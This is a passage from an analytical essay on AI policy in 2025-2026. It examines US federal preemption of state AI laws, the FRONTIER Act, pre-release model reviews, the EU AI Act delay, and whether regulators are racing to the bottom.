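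President Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and directed officials to deny some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws. The order's exemption for state laws on some subjects, including child safety, applies only to its plans for future legislation.

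Trump gave two main reasons for the order. One was that 50 different sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, which is an ordinary argument for a common rulebook. The other was that America was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and its companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. He didn't argue that developers would move abroad or that a rival country had laxer rules, so the order is good evidence of a race for strategic advantage but not of competition to attract companies.

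By late November 2026, none of the main federal attempts had become a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But at least one state had weakened its law. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which Trump had criticised by name in the order, faced lawsuits from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. Before any court ruled, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a law based mainly on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

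Colorado may well have retreated in response to a more powerful government, which was suing the state over its rule. This wasn't a race to the bottom between states, since that kind of pressure can lower standards even if no company would ever move.

Congress may still write a national law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). They followed it with the narrower FRONTIER Act. According to *Frontier Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. It would also let the federal government restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

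In November, Trahan instead called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. Suppose, using the safety levels from the two-bloc model, that one state requires 0.6, another requires 0.2, and Congress sets a national standard of 0.4. If the national standard replaces state laws, both states end up at 0.4. If it is a floor, the laxer state rises to 0.4 and the stricter one stays at 0.6, so a captured or careless Congress would do much less damage.

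A floor also has a drawback for developers who make one product for the whole country, because the strictest large state may in effect set the national standard. Trump complained in the order that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. A floor would also lead to disputes about which state laws are "more protective", such as whether a law that required more testing but less public reporting would qualify.

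### Moves towards more control

The federal government took more control over the most advanced models while trying to weaken state laws. Just before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the government can get access to a model up to 30 days before its release, and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

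Companies have had less choice than this suggests. The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic, issued under export controls, kept two of the company's models unavailable until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders can't tell how often the reviews have made a model safer.

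These steps don't necessarily contradict the strategic motive in Trump's earlier order. The order to Anthropic targeted foreign users, as a government trying to keep a lead would also do. Because Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, one government's rule changed a product worldwide for those weeks, which is how the Brussels effect is supposed to work.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for more safety work. Its six signatories agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are voluntary, and neither deadline had arrived by early December. Even so, the request for auditors suggests that the government is not concerned only with speed.

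Britain has been slower to make its own rules. Chatham House observes that the British government promised to regulate AI but then focused on winning American investment and aligning its business environment more closely with America's. This comes closer to regulatory competition than anything in the EU's law, because the government held back regulation while trying to attract foreign companies.

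In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", in which countries would agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain plans to pursue the compact while leading the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham indicated that the international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). An agreement could free Britain from choosing between safety and investment. But if each country waits for an agreement before passing its own law, slow negotiations could delay all of those laws.

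The United States and China are also talking about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for discussing incidents. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said that both countries should keep AI under human control. Neither side announced a standard that an inspector could check. The incident channel may be more useful for now, because mistaking an accident for an attack could be dangerous even if neither government wanted to race.

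### Other reasons for weaker rules

Lobbying explains part of what happened in Europe. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE, which published *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), led calls to simplify the AI Act from early 2025, months before the Commission proposed doing so. Chatham House reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50 percent in the four years to 2025, reaching $175 million.

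Comparing companies' requests with the final law gives a rough idea of their influence. One technology association asked for fixed start dates for the high-risk duties and got exactly the dates it proposed. Business groups wanted sector laws to replace the Act for products that already have safety rules. They got this for machinery, but only a more limited way of removing overlaps for products such as toys and medical devices. Telecoms companies wanted a longer delay than they got. The technology association also wanted companies to have a year to start marking AI-generated content, but lawmakers gave them four months. After consumer and civil-society groups objected, lawmakers kept the registration duty that the Commission had wanted to drop. Industry clearly had influence, but it would probably have got more of what it asked for if it had fully captured the process.

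EU officials themselves attributed the postponement to cost, and some evidence supports them. Companies can't follow unfinished standards, and the Commission has acknowledged that some of its original estimates of compliance costs may have been too low. If missing standards were the real problem, the duties should take effect in December 2027, provided the standards are ready. Another postponement after the standards were finished would be much stronger evidence than this one that Europe was competing with laxer countries.

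Governments may also have changed their minds about how dangerous AI is. In America, a change of government mattered at least as much, since Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in January 2025, within days of taking office. In 2026, governments seem to have shifted towards wanting more control, at least over particular risks. The EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent after a scandal involving Grok, xAI's chatbot, and the US began reviewing advanced models before release. Officials who had simply come to think AI was safer would have had little reason to do either.

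Chatham House attributes Europe's retreat to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and reluctance to hold back growth. That is plausible, but only the concern about growth resembles competition to attract companies, and it might have led the EU to cut red tape even if no other country had AI rules. To separate these motives, researchers would need to know which companies officials expected to gain or lose, and whether those expectations affected particular rules.

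### Which outcome the record fits

Lancieri and colleagues describe AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. Within one country, the government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade the rule, and the government responds to evasion by tolerating it or stepping up enforcement, for instance by extending the law to conduct abroad that affects its citizens. Companies can also leave the market. The game has four possible outcomes:

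- The country has no AI rules, because officials see little harm, industry has captured them or enforcement costs too much.
- Companies comply and adapt their products to local rules.
- Some companies comply and others evade the rules.
- Companies withdraw, as Google did from China over censorship.

American chip controls followed this game closely. Chinese developers avoided them by renting chips abroad, and the US government responded by extending its rules to foreign data centres. In Europe, most large developers have agreed to the code of practice, while a few companies have withheld products. The EU budgeted only €1 billion to implement and enforce the whole AI Act, according to Chatham House, so some evasion seems likely once the high-risk duties begin.

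When several countries regulate, each government's choice affects the others. Lancieri and colleagues again describe four outcomes, and the last column of the table compares each outcome with events up to December 2026.

| International outcome | What happens | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries keep different rules and tolerate some evasion | Fits most AI products |
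| Harmonisation | Governments agree on common rules or recognise each other's | Talks and proposed principles, but no common standard |
| Unilateral imposition | Companies adopt one large market's strict rules everywhere | Little evidence for AI |
| Global fragmentation | Countries insist on separate systems, whatever the cost | Fits chips and China's controls on data and foreign AI |

Chatham House concludes that the Brussels effect has not yet appeared in AI, because many governments that might have copied the EU turned away from strict rules or towards the US and China. This is good evidence about governments but not about companies, which may choose to apply European rules elsewhere, as Apple did when it adopted USB-C chargers worldwide. A developer that improves a model's safeguards to satisfy the European code may well sell the same model everywhere, but nobody seems to have measured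 how often this happens.

Lancieri and colleagues predicted "strategic fragmentation", in which countries insist on independence over resources such as computing power and training data but cooperate where they benefit. The record fits this fairly well. Governments are dividing the world's supply of advanced chips while American companies freely download Chinese models. The prediction was less accurate about the United States. Lancieri and colleagues expected the administration to stay close to the industry's commercial interests and didn't foresee that it would make a leading American company withdraw its best models.

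In their published article, Lancieri and colleagues argue that governments choose between tolerating arbitrage and accepting fragmentation, which closes the gaps between their rules but gives up a shared market. Countries with similar interests may form clubs to avoid both. However, Lancieri and colleagues worry most that companies will persuade governments everywhere to adopt the same weak rules. The closest example so far would be an American law that set a low national standard and stopped states from exceeding it, so it matters a great deal whether the FRONTIER Act sets a floor or a ceiling for state rules.
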